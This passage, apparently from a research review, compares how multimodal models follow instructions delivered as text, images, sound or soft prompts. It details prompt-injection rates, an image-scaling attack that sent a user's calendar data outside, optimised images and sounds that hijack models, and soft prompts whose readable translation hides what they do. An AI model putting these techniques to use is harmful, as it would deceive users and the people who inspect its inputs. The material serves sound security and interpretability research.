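A model can transcribe an image correctly and still use it less well than typed text. In Ge's tests, Qwen3.8-27B answered 92.7% of questions correctly when it read the articles as text and 88.2% when it read them as images, and it wrote about twice as much reasoning with the images. When Ge gave Kimi-K3 its own transcription of the images, it did about as well as with the original text, so the words it missed in transcribing can't explain its difficulty with the images.

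Shi measured this on questions where the model's transcript of an image contained the correct answer. The gap is

$$G = \text{accuracy from the transcript} - \text{accuracy from the image}.$$

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.4% from its transcript and 55.7% from the image when the characters were 15 pixels tall, a gap of 10.7 points. Enlarging the characters to 24 pixels reduced the gap to 3.8 points but required 2.6 times as many image vectors. Larger models in the same family transcribed more accurately, but their gaps were just as large.

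Models that reason before answering had small gaps or none. GPT-6.1's was 3.6 points, and Gemini 4 had none. The two models whose reasoning Shi examined usually quoted the relevant text first, which turned it into ordinary tokens. When Shi made them skip the reasoning, their gaps widened to 11 and 13 points. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes a similar gap to models being less likely to reason step by step about visual input. This seems to conflict with Ge's finding that images lengthen reasoning. Ge suggests that a model without a reasoning phase may answer a harder input too early, while a model with such a phase reasons for longer.

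*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as images and as a mixture of the two. The researchers counted only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly. The share of these that a model answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for the weakest model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. The lowest scores probably overstate the effect of images, because a model that mostly guesses will give inconsistent answers even when the format doesn't change.

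These experiments measure how well models use information, which is different from following instructions. A three-word instruction may not need the careful searching that long documents do.

### The same instruction in different forms

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of typed instructions with instructions in images. The researchers wrote 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in French or in German, or to write about a cat or a dog. When six vision-language models received one instruction alone, they followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or in an image. When they received one instruction as text and the other as an image, all six followed the text more often. The ratio was about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers varied the order and which instruction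 was in the image, so neither explains the difference.

A model can thus follow ordinary requests about as often from an image as from typed text, yet still follow the typed text when the two conflict. The study counted compliance and did not compare output probabilities, so even the match on single instructions is approximate.

The preference carries over to prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains an instruction meant to hijack the model. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues gave models documents containing such instructions, first as text and then as images of the same text. They gave two other models the documents as text and as synthetic speech. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to use the tool named in the injected instruction, for example to transfer money.

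| Model | Alternative to text | Attacks that succeeded as text | Attacks that succeeded in the other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Image | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Image | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Image | 80.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Image | 98.2% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | Image | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | Speech | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Speech | 50.5% | 15.8% |

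The models still answered questions about the documents well, so they had processed the content. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose turning all untrusted text into images as a defence. How well this works depends on the model. When human experts and automated searches tried many attacks on a set of banking tasks, at least one attack succeeded in 9.5% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with images, down from 97.6% with text. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.8%.

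They attribute the preference to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches models to do as users ask, because this training consists mostly of typed instructions. Qwen3.5-9B followed 2.4% of injected text instructions before instruction tuning and 69.0% after it, while the rate for instructions in images rose only from 0% to 4.8%. InternVL3.5-38B fits the explanation less well. Even before instruction tuning, it followed 50.0% of the text instructions but only 2.4% of those in images, so some of the preference must have come from earlier training.

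A second experiment gives stronger evidence that training matters. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions presented as images. The success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training data contained no attacks. Developers who train models to operate computers from screenshots might unintentionally weaken the preference in the same way.

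An image may be worse than text at overriding a user's instruction but better at getting past a refusal. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues cite several studies in which models refused a harmful request as text but complied when it came as a carefully designed image. They explain both differences by treating refusal and obedience as separate behaviours that are each weaker for images.

*Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of spoken and typed instructions. Speakers of 11 languages recorded written instructions for nine tasks, such as "Summarise this meeting", with ten wordings for each task. Qwen2.5-Omni did worse with spoken instructions whenever the output was text. Its translations of written text scored 81.4 with typed instructions and 71.0 with spoken ones, and its word error rate in transcription rose from 12.6% to 17.1%. The difference was only about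 one point for summaries of written text, and the model did about equally well with either form of instruction when the output was speech.

Phi-4 Multimodal's word error rate in transcription rose from 17% to 332%. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra words, and a rate this high means the model was not doing the task. A separate speech recogniser transcribed the spoken instructions with an error rate of about 13%, so most of the recordings were intelligible. These scores measure the quality of the finished work, so they cannot separate failing to follow an instruction from following it badly.

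Models also retain information about the channel an input came through. Cho and Park gave three models audio and image versions of the same questions. From a model's internal vector at the point where it gives its answer, they could tell almost perfectly which version it had received. A model could in principle use this information to give images or recordings less authority, but this result does not show that any model does. Another signal in the same study predicted when the two versions would get different answers, but altering it hardly changed the answers.

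### Instructions in photographs and on screens

In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2025), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues added text to everyday photographs instructing GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to ignore the picture and output a chosen phrase. When the text was plainly visible, success rates for the 12 wordings ranged from 73% to 100%. When the researchers made the text hard for people to notice, the best configuration succeeded 64% of the time. The model received only the photograph, with no typed request to compete with the instruction, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

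*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that already had a task from a user. It placed instructions in what the agents saw on five platforms, including Amazon, BBC and email. On Amazon, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 attempted the injected action in 5.6% of runs and completed it in 4.4%. With the newer Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 47.8% and 31.7%. Agents that worked through a web browser typically attempted the action every time on three platforms. However, such agents often receive a page's text as well as a screenshot, so their results may not reflect reading from pixels alone.

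Both studies used models that are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. In the banking tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, at least one attack delivered as an image succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 11.9% of cases. That rate is much lower than the rates for most of the other models, though the attacks and tasks also differed from those in the earlier studies.

### When the model receives a different picture

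People may also see a different image from the one the model receives, because many systems shrink large images first. Resizing software calculates each new pixel from one or more of the old ones, so fine detail can disappear and patterns can emerge that were not noticeable at full size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that an image can look harmless at full size and contain a legible instruction once a system has shrunk it.

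The company demonstrated this on several Google products, including the Gemini app's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another AI service. In one test, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, which then sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The harm also depended on the assistant's settings, which allowed it to use the connected tools without asking for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, displayed the full-size picture but gave the model the smaller one.

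Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a system has to alter an image, the company advises showing users the version that the model will receive. It also recommends requiring the user's explicit consent before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

### Why these directives remain readable

Even after an encoder has turned a written or spoken instruction into vectors, anyone who has the exact image or recording that entered the encoder can in principle read or hear the instruction, quote it and compare it with what the user asked for. A soft prompt or a trained cache contains no sentence to read, even for an inspector who has every number in it.

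However, the inspector needs the copy that the model received, because software may have resized the original upload. Faint or tiny lettering may also be hard to see. When Shi enlarged images without adding any information, the share of passages in which Qwen3-VL-8B could recognise the answer rose from 49% with characters 9 pixels tall to 86% at 15 pixels. Failing to read words in an image at one size therefore doesn't show that it contains none. Images optimised to steer a model without containing words are harder to inspect, because there is no text to find.

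## Images and sounds optimised to act like a written prompt

An optimised image starts as an ordinary photograph or random noise. Software then uses the same gradient method that trains soft prompts to adjust the pixels until a model given the image responds in a chosen way. The image need not contain any words. Some experimenters have tried only to make the model output one fixed sentence, whatever the user asks. Others have tried to make it answer every question as it would with a particular prompt, which is much harder but necessary for the image to be equivalent to that prompt.

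### Prompt matching

Bailey and colleagues devised prompt matching to make an image replace a particular written prompt. The experimenter picks a prompt $p$, an ordinary picture $I$ and a large set of requests $R$. For each request, the model receives the picture, the prompt and the request, and the experimenter records its probabilities for every next token. The model then receives the candidate image $x$ and the same request, without the prompt. The optimisation changes the pixels of $x$ to bring the model's probabilities closer to those recorded with the prompt:

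$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_{r \in R} \sum_t H\big(P(\cdot \mid I, p, r, y_{<t}),\; P(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t})\big).$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, $H(P,Q) = -\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)$. It equals the KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on the image, so minimising one also minimises the other.

The requests come from a general collection of instructions unrelated to the prompt, so the experimenter does not have to write thousands of example answers about, say, an Eiffel Tower that stands in Rome. This depends on using probabilities as targets. Suppose a user asks for a European city with a famous tower. Without the prompt, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Rome" 2%, and with the prompt 70% and 22%. It would probably answer "Paris" either way, but the change in probabilities shows the prompt's effect. Bailey and colleagues argue that the text of the answers alone would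 contain too little information to learn from.

Some of their training requests were related to the prompt. These included variations on "Repeat your previous sentence", which a prompted model would presumably answer by reciting the prompt. Part of the training therefore rewarded the image for making the model state the prompt's content directly.

### Why matching outputs worked and matching embeddings failed

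A more direct approach would be to change the pixels until the image's vectors equal the prompt's embeddings, so that the language model receives the same numbers from the image as from the prompt. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues tried this on two early open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). It failed, as it later did for Bailey and colleagues.

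Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the failure to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy different regions of the space they share. The image encoder and the table of token embeddings come from different models and were not trained to produce similar vectors. The researchers could not make an image or sound whose embedding came near that of a text prompt. The number of vectors can also differ. PandaGPT's encoder turns a whole image into one vector, the same size as a single token's embedding, so it cannot reproduce the ten vectors of a ten-token prompt. And if an image's vectors did match those of a prompt, the model could no longer answer questions about the image.

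Matching outputs avoids the gap because many different inputs lead to the same output. Suppose a model receives two numbers and its output depends only on their sum. The prompt is the pair (1, 3), with a sum of 4, and the image encoder can produce only pairs whose first number is at least 10. Minimising the distance to the prompt leads to (10, 3), whose sum is 13. Matching the output can lead to (10, −6), which is further from the prompt but has the right sum.

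Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around the gap more crudely, by optimising an image so that the model's first reply stated an instruction the user could read, such as to talk like a pirate. That reply stayed in the model's context and acted as a prompt, so the model followed the instruction in later replies.

### The Eiffel Tower test

Bailey and colleagues tested prompt matching on LLaVA, using a prompt that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, next to the Colosseum. They wrote 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is, and judged the replies by hand. All 20 replies were consistent with Rome when the prompt was typed, and 17 were when they replaced it with an image optimised with no limit on pixel changes. With the image, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower, so the image did more than make the model repeat the prompt.

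The images worked much less well when they had to resemble an ordinary photograph. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The table compares images made by prompt matching with images that Bailey and colleagues optimised to make the model output one fixed sentence.

| Largest change to any colour value | Success of prompt matching | Success with a fixed sentence |
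|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 94% |
| 8/255 | 5% | 99% |
| 16/255 | 10% | 99% |
| 32/255 | 40% | 100% |
| 64/255 | 70% | – |
| No limit | 85% | 100% |

According to the paper's abstract, every type of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and needed only small changes to the image. Both claims are true of the fixed-sentence attack. Prompt matching exceeded 80% only when there was no limit on how much the pixels could change, and it worked on one question in 20 when the limit was 8/255.

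The test also had only 20 questions, so a score of 17 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The prompt should affect the answers to all 20, so the test cannot show whether the image also changed answers that the prompt would not have changed.

An image can carry an instruction whose output depends on what the user types. Bailey and colleagues made an image that caused LLaVA to write a command to send an email containing the user's text. It worked in 96% of tests when each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of its range, and in 73% when the limit was 8/255. An optimised string of text tokens never achieved this, and it made the model output a fixed sentence in only 13.5% of tests, which is consistent with discrete tokens being hard to optimise.

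The boundary between a wordless image and a written one can blur. In some experiments, the optimised pixels formed a patch that had to work anywhere in the picture. Recognisable objects and pieces of text appeared in some of these patches, although nobody had asked for them.

### Twelve instructions on three models

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of typed instructions with optimised images, testing 12 instructions. Their Spanish results on three models were an early example of models obeying an image that was not equivalent to a typed instruction. As in the Spanish test, they optimised each photograph towards answers that ChatGPT had written while following the instruction, then asked new questions about the same photograph. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted each of eight instructions when the model received no instruction, the typed instruction or the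 image.

| Instruction | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
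| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Promote an investment | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |

The other four instructions were to write in English, use a formal style, keep a neutral tone and include a web link in every answer. The models mostly did the first three anyway.

The gap between the images and typed instructions varies far more than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe the two as comparable on all 12. On LLaVA, for example, the typed instruction worked much better than the image for a positive tone and much worse for an informal style.

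The image did better than the typed instruction in 25 of the 36 combinations of instruction and model. In many of these 25, the typed instruction barely worked. InstructBLIP wrote formally in 94% of its answers with no instruction, but in only 13% when asked to be formal. It also became less negative when asked to be negative. Such cases are little evidence that an image can imitate a typed instruction that the model follows.

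The models could still discuss the pictures. ChatGPT judged about 96% of their answers relevant to both the question and the photograph. The images resemble a written prompt in this respect, because a typed request for Spanish also leaves a model able to recognise what is in a picture.

The strength of an image's effect also depends on how much its pixel values may change. On MiniGPT-4, lowering the limit on the change to each value from 32/255 to 16/255 reduced positive answers from 44% to 26%. A looser limit, which capped only the total change, raised them to 83%, compared with 61% for the typed instruction.

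### The claim that images unlock suppressed abilities

LLaVA answers in Spanish when prompted with an image but not when asked in text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some of the underlying language model's ability to follow instructions. If so, their images, acting as soft prompts, would elicit abilities that typed prompts no longer can. They add that prompt matching could not do this, because its targets come from the model's own responses to text.

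The idea is plausible for Spanish. A photograph optimised on a few dozen answers could hardly give LLaVA the ability to write Spanish, so the model must already have had it. This fits the evidence that prefixes mostly select existing skills. The idea isn't needed to explain the investment advice, because every target answer ended with the same sentence, and Bailey and colleagues had shown that an image can make a model output a fixed sentence.

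The other cases are harder to interpret because the images were trained on answers written by ChatGPT. Like soft prompts trained on example answers, the images could have picked up ChatGPT's way of sounding partisan or cheerful, even if the target model had never written that way in response to a prompt. A better test would train the images on answers that the underlying language model, Llama 2 in LLaVA's case, gives to the typed instruction without any picture. If those images restored the behaviour in LLaVA, suppression would be a much more convincing explanation.

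The typed baseline was also narrow, because Zhang and colleagues used only one wording for each instruction. LLaVA might have answered in Spanish if they had phrased the request differently or written it in Spanish. Their results show that an image can succeed where one typed sentence failed, but they would have needed to try many written prompts to show that none would have worked.

### Matching activations in later layers

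The gap between image and text vectors is an obstacle at the point where the two enter the language model, but experimenters can choose a target further on. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, started from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed each vector from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting answers, such as flattering and honest ones. They then optimised an image $x$ to have the same effect on the activations as adding the vector would:

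$$\min_x \sum_{r}\sum_{l,k} \lambda_l\, \big\| h_{l,k}(x, r) - \big(h_{l,k}(I, r) + v_l\big) \big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{l,k}$ is the activation in layer $l$ at position $k$, $I$ is a neutral picture, $v_l$ is the steering vector and $\lambda_l$ is the weight on layer $l$. The positions are near the start of the answer, where the model is processing text whether or not the image is altered. The target and the image's effect are both activations at text positions, so the modality gap does not arise.

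Phute and Balakrishnan gave two models pairs of possible answers and measured the share of probability each model assigned to one answer in the pair. The table gives this share for sycophantic answers, which agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and for answers that accept being shut down.

| Model and goal | No steering | System prompt | Steering vector | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, less sycophancy | 69.1 | 67.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
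| Idefics2, less sycophancy | 75.5 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, more acceptance of shutdown | 52.3 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Idefics2, more acceptance of shutdown | 45.6 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

The images had nearly the same effect as the steering vectors they were meant to imitate. They matched the system prompts only on shutdown, because the system prompts asking for less sycophancy had almost no effect. Choosing between two prepared answers is also an easier test than writing a reply, and a shift in the probabilities of those answers may not carry over to open conversation.

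Unlike the Eiffel Tower test, this study included unrelated requests. On about 14,000 general-knowledge questions, the images for sycophancy and shutdown changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Some learned caches disturbed unrelated answers much more. The images could still have changed the style or confidence of the answers without affecting accuracy.

### One image with many questions

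A written prompt works whatever the user asks next, but an optimised image may depend on the question paired with it in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, measured this on three open models with fixed target sentences, counting a success only if the output matched the target exactly. Each cell of the table gives the success percentage for an ordinary optimisation method, then for their own method.

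| Question asked with the image | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the optimisation | 69 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 27 / 88 |
| Reworded | 52 / 86 | 34 / 97 | 12 / 79 |
| Unrelated | 24 / 67 | 4 / 96 | 2 / 66 |

An image optimised with the ordinary method nearly always controlled InternVL-2.5 on one question but almost never on an unrelated one. Wang and colleagues found that images kept working when the answer's tokens attended more to the image than to the text, and failed when a new question broke this pattern. Their method therefore directly rewards attention to the image. Removing this reward while keeping the method's other improvements cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14% for one target sentence on InternVL-2.5.

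This solution suits fixed sentences better than instructions. A model can output a fixed sentence without attending to the question, but it has to attend to the question to answer it in Spanish. Pushing attention towards the image might therefore make a general instruction less effective.

Wang and colleagues also optimised learned vectors, appended to the question, instead of pixels. With these vectors, the ordinary method succeeded 91% of the time even when the question was unrelated. This test used a different set of questions, so the comparison with pixels is loose, but the result fits the expectation that vectors inserted directly are easier to use as instructions than pixels that must pass through an encoder.

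### From one model to another

An attacker without a model's weights needs images optimised on another model to transfer. Bailey and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA output a fixed sentence and tried them on BLIP-2, another open model. They also tested the reverse. The success rate was 0% in both directions. In informal tests, images that carried the Eiffel Tower prompt did not transfer either.

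They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still never on BLIP-2. The image raised the probability BLIP-2 gave to the sentence, but not enough for the model to write it. *VISOR++* (2025), a follow-up to the steering work, similarly reports that one image optimised on two models steered both about as well as their own steering vectors in most cases.

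Zhang and colleagues report better transfer. Images optimised on MiniGPT-4 for a positive tone raised positive answers from 13% to 47% on LLaVA and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. On GPT-4o, the only closed model they tried, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% with the positive-tone images, and images optimised for a negative tone barely changed the share of negative answers.

Some of this transfer probably comes from selection, because the researchers tried ten versions of each image saved during optimisation and reported the one that worked best. This may be why the images from MiniGPT-4 produced more positive answers on LLaVA than images optimised on LLaVA itself, which reached 41%. The version of InstructBLIP they used is also built on the same language model as MiniGPT-4, so the two models were not entirely different.

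*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why such images seldom transfer. One network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input. A second network has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects them equally. But the same change $\delta$ to the internal representation shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

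In two dimensions, let $w$ and $\delta$ both be (1, 0), so that the first network's output rises by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is (0, 1) and the other network's output does not change. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on one network has an effect on the other that is, on average, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its original size. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to go in the intended direction or the opposite one.

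A soft prompt changes a model's representation, while a typed prompt is an input that all language models share. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts optimised on one language model rarely worked on others with embeddings of the same length, whereas optimised strings of text can transfer. They argue that images behave more like soft prompts when developers attach an image encoder to a finished language model. Images transferred between such models when the models' projectors produced geometrically similar vectors.

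Real models are not random rotations of one another, and these experiments were attempts to defeat safety training, so the rates for ordinary instructions may differ. Still, the argument suggests that fine-tuned copies of one open model are most at risk, because they probably keep similar representations. An image optimised on the original could well work on many of them.

### Closed models in 2026

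Optimised images do transfer to closed models when the aim is to change what a picture seems to show. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered pictures slightly so that models would describe a different scene. They optimised the images on a group of open models and tested them on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Up to 93% of the images succeeded when the researchers had not queried the target model beforehand, and up to 97% succeeded when they could first observe how it responded to variations of the picture.

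These models have since been superseded, but they were far stronger than LLaVA, and images optimised to carry instructions to LLaVA had failed to work on other models. The goal may explain the difference. Image encoders from different developers all have to recognise a dog as a dog, so if several of them recognise a pattern as a dog, another probably will too. But two models need not use the same internal vectors for "answer in Spanish". Bailey and colleagues similarly distinguished changing the data in an image from hiding an instruction there, and warned that methods for the first could not simply be extended to the second.

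A picture can act as an instruction if the model interprets it as containing text. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, used this to attack closed models. They added a faint overlay of text to a photograph, then optimised the photograph so that open image encoders would represent it like a picture of the same words. No colour value changed by more than 16/255.

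When asked to caption the photograph, the models instead produced something close to the chosen sentence in 74% of tests for GPT-4o, 53% for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 2.5 and 7% for Claude 4.5. A judge model rated similarity to the sentence, apparently on a scale up to 1, and the threshold for success was lenient, at anything above 0.3. GPT-4o's average score was 0.34. A model may also have included the words in its caption as it would the text of a street sign, without treating them as an instruction.

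A second task avoids most of these problems. The models answered science questions about pictures, and the images were meant to make them reply "None of the above" every time. This worked in 82% of tests on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-5, 79% on Gemini 2.5 and 2% on Claude 4.5. The average similarity scores were about as high as the success rates, so most successes were close matches.

Much of the attack's success came from the words themselves. In the captioning task on GPT-4o, success fell from 74% to 54% without the faint overlay, and to 22% when the optimisation no longer aimed for a picture of the words. Ding and colleagues had therefore produced a hidden form of written text. In prompt matching, by contrast, the optimiser has no sentence to draw and searches for any pixels that reproduce the behaviour.

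Images have also made recent models act against a user's interests. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes a method that refines an image by trial and error, using only the target model's responses. The resulting images caused models to disclose personal information or misuse tools in more than 82% of tests on Qwen3.6-27B and 47% on GPT-5.5, although the user's request was unrelated to these actions. Earlier image attacks on frontier models had been much weaker than text attacks, but this one worked in some cases where an adaptive text attack failed. In one demonstration, an image from an untrusted Discord user led an agent to overwrite a file called TOOLS.md, which made further harmful actions possible.

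These success rates measure whether a model took a harmful action, not how closely the image's effect resembles that of a written prompt. The studies in which images carried general instructions about tone, language or belief used models from 2023 and 2024. Prompt matching would be difficult to repeat on a closed model, because outsiders may not even be able to see its full output probabilities. Without them, testing whether an image and a written prompt have equivalent effects would require comparing large samples of answers.

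### Optimised sound

Work on sound began with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Muting Whisper* (2024) optimised a short sound that had the same effect as the special token that ends a transcript. When the sound was placed before a recording, Whisper output nothing. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina, 2024) optimised another sound that made Whisper translate speech when it was set to transcribe. Both sounds worked on recordings that had not been used to optimise them.

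Unlike Whisper, which has only a few tasks, newer speech models take written instructions. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sound could override such an instruction in Qwen2-Audio. They told the model to translate English speech into French and optimised a few seconds of sound to make it transcribe the speech in English instead. The target transcripts came from Qwen2-Audio's own response to a typed request to transcribe, so this is the closest audio counterpart to prompt matching, although the targets were text rather than probabilities.

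When the written instruction asked for a translation, the sound worked almost as well as a typed request to transcribe. The model's transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3% with the sound and 5.2% with the typed request. The sound worked equally well when the instruction asked for a translation into Chinese, which the optimisation had not covered.

Ma and colleagues then asked for something other than translation. The table shows the average probability, according to a language detector, that the model's replies were in English.

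| Written request | English without the sound | English with the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | 17.5% | 96.0% |
| Translate into Chinese | 32.0% | 96.0% |
| Identify the speaker's gender and reply in French | 17.8% | 95.3% |
| Identify the speaker's gender and reply in Chinese | 12.9% | 57.6% |

On the questions about gender, the model still answered correctly about 90% of the time, almost as often as before, so it was not transcribing. The sound now acted more like an instruction to use English. When Ma and colleagues used human transcripts as targets, the resulting sound did nearly as well on translation requests, with a word error rate of 7.2%, so a test of translation alone would barely have distinguished the two sounds. On the gender questions, however, it often made the model transcribe the speech, and accuracy fell to between 56% and 67%.

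An optimised sound can also act only on speech that meets a condition. Ma and colleagues optimised one to stop the model from transcribing English speech but not French. It suppressed 85% of the English transcripts and none of the French ones. A sound meant to suppress only French transcripts worked less well, suppressing 62% of them and 3% of the English ones.

The method of choosing output tokens also affected the results. On IBM's Granite-Speech, a sound meant to silence the model worked on 98.5% of recordings when the model always took the most likely next token, but on only 46% when the software compared several candidate transcripts under a setting that favoured longer ones. Ma and colleagues optimised every sound with access to the target model's weights, and they expect attacks without such access could perform quite differently.

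## Translating learned vectors back into words

A host that receives a soft prompt from a supplier can inspect every number in it and still not know what the prompt makes the model do. Researchers have tried to turn such vectors back into text, first by looking up the words closest to them and later by having a model write a description, called a verbalisation. Some of these descriptions are accurate, but it is much harder to establish that a description is complete.

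### The nearest word to each vector

The obvious method compares each vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and writes down the closest one. If $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, the vector $p_i$ becomes

$$\hat{w}_i = \arg\max_w \; e_w \cdot p_i.$$

Some researchers measure closeness by distance or angle instead. If the vectors are unaltered copies of a written prompt's embeddings, measuring by distance recovers the exact text.

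Training seldom produces such copies. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, Maher examined four vectors that imitated "Be concise" and closed 97% of the gap to the prompted model. The tokens nearest to them were "London" and words meaning "of individuals" in Bengali, "to intimidate" in Chinese and "became" in Korean. Their cosine similarity to the vectors was about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes soft prompts of ten vectors each for four arithmetic tasks. The same rare musical symbol was the nearest token to all 40 vectors, so addition and multiplication had identical translations.

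The nearest tokens can still have some effect. The same study trained soft prompts for finding objects in pictures, then replaced each vector with its nearest token. On six of eight datasets, the tokens kept about a third of the improvement. On the other two, they performed worse than using no soft prompt.

In the 2023 workshop paper *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those containing natural language. They warn that directly comparing soft prompts with natural language may therefore be misleading.

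### Soft prompts that project to a chosen text

The lookup can also give a fluent answer that is wrong. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, proposed that for any task and any text $w$ there is a soft prompt $\tilde{p}$ of the same length such that

$$\big|\ell(\tilde{p}) - \ell(p^*)\big| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{w}(\tilde{p}) = w,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on test data, $p^*$ is the best soft prompt of that length and $\Delta$ is small. In other words, a nearly optimal soft prompt can have nearest tokens that spell out whatever text someone picks, even a text that contradicts the task.

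To look for such prompts, they added to the usual training loss a penalty that grew with the distance between the vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text. They used GPT-2 with 774 million weights and five classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The 62 chosen texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large corpus.

On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was 2% or less. On the fifth, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and the relative loss was 2.3%. One soft prompt that rated films on a five-point scale projected to a line of code. The chosen texts were irrelevant to the tasks but did not contradict them,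 so the main experiment did not test the part of the hypothesis about contradictory texts.

The few mismatched words sometimes revealed the task. In one sentence about "passive sheep", the projection replaced "passive" with "terrible", which was one of the five ratings. An inspector might notice the odd word, but would have no such clue when every word matched.

Two vectors can project to the same word and still affect a model differently. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "good" with the embedding (1, 0) and "bad" with the embedding (0, 1). Every vector whose first number is larger than its second projects to "good", including both (3, 2) and (3, −50). The network's later layers receive very different inputs from these two vectors and can respond very differently. Khashabi and colleagues argue that deep networks can exploit such differences even within a small region. This fits their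 results on film reviews, where making prompts project to a chosen text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to match to a chosen text, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

Researchers also trained soft prompts to project to correct descriptions of their tasks. These prompts lost an average of 1.6% in accuracy, about the same as the 1.5% lost by prompts that projected to irrelevant text. So even when a soft prompt projects to a correct description of its task, that is no evidence that the prompt works because of what the words mean.

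This is compatible with the finding that soft prompts usually lie away from word embeddings. Training without a penalty tends to move prompts away from them, but effective prompts also exist nearby, and a trainer who wants one can find it.

### Rewarding readable prompts

Another approach is to make readability part of the training. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, set two requirements. A prompt is faithful if its translation into tokens has the same effect as the original vectors, and scrutable if people can understand the translation. They measured scrutability by perplexity,

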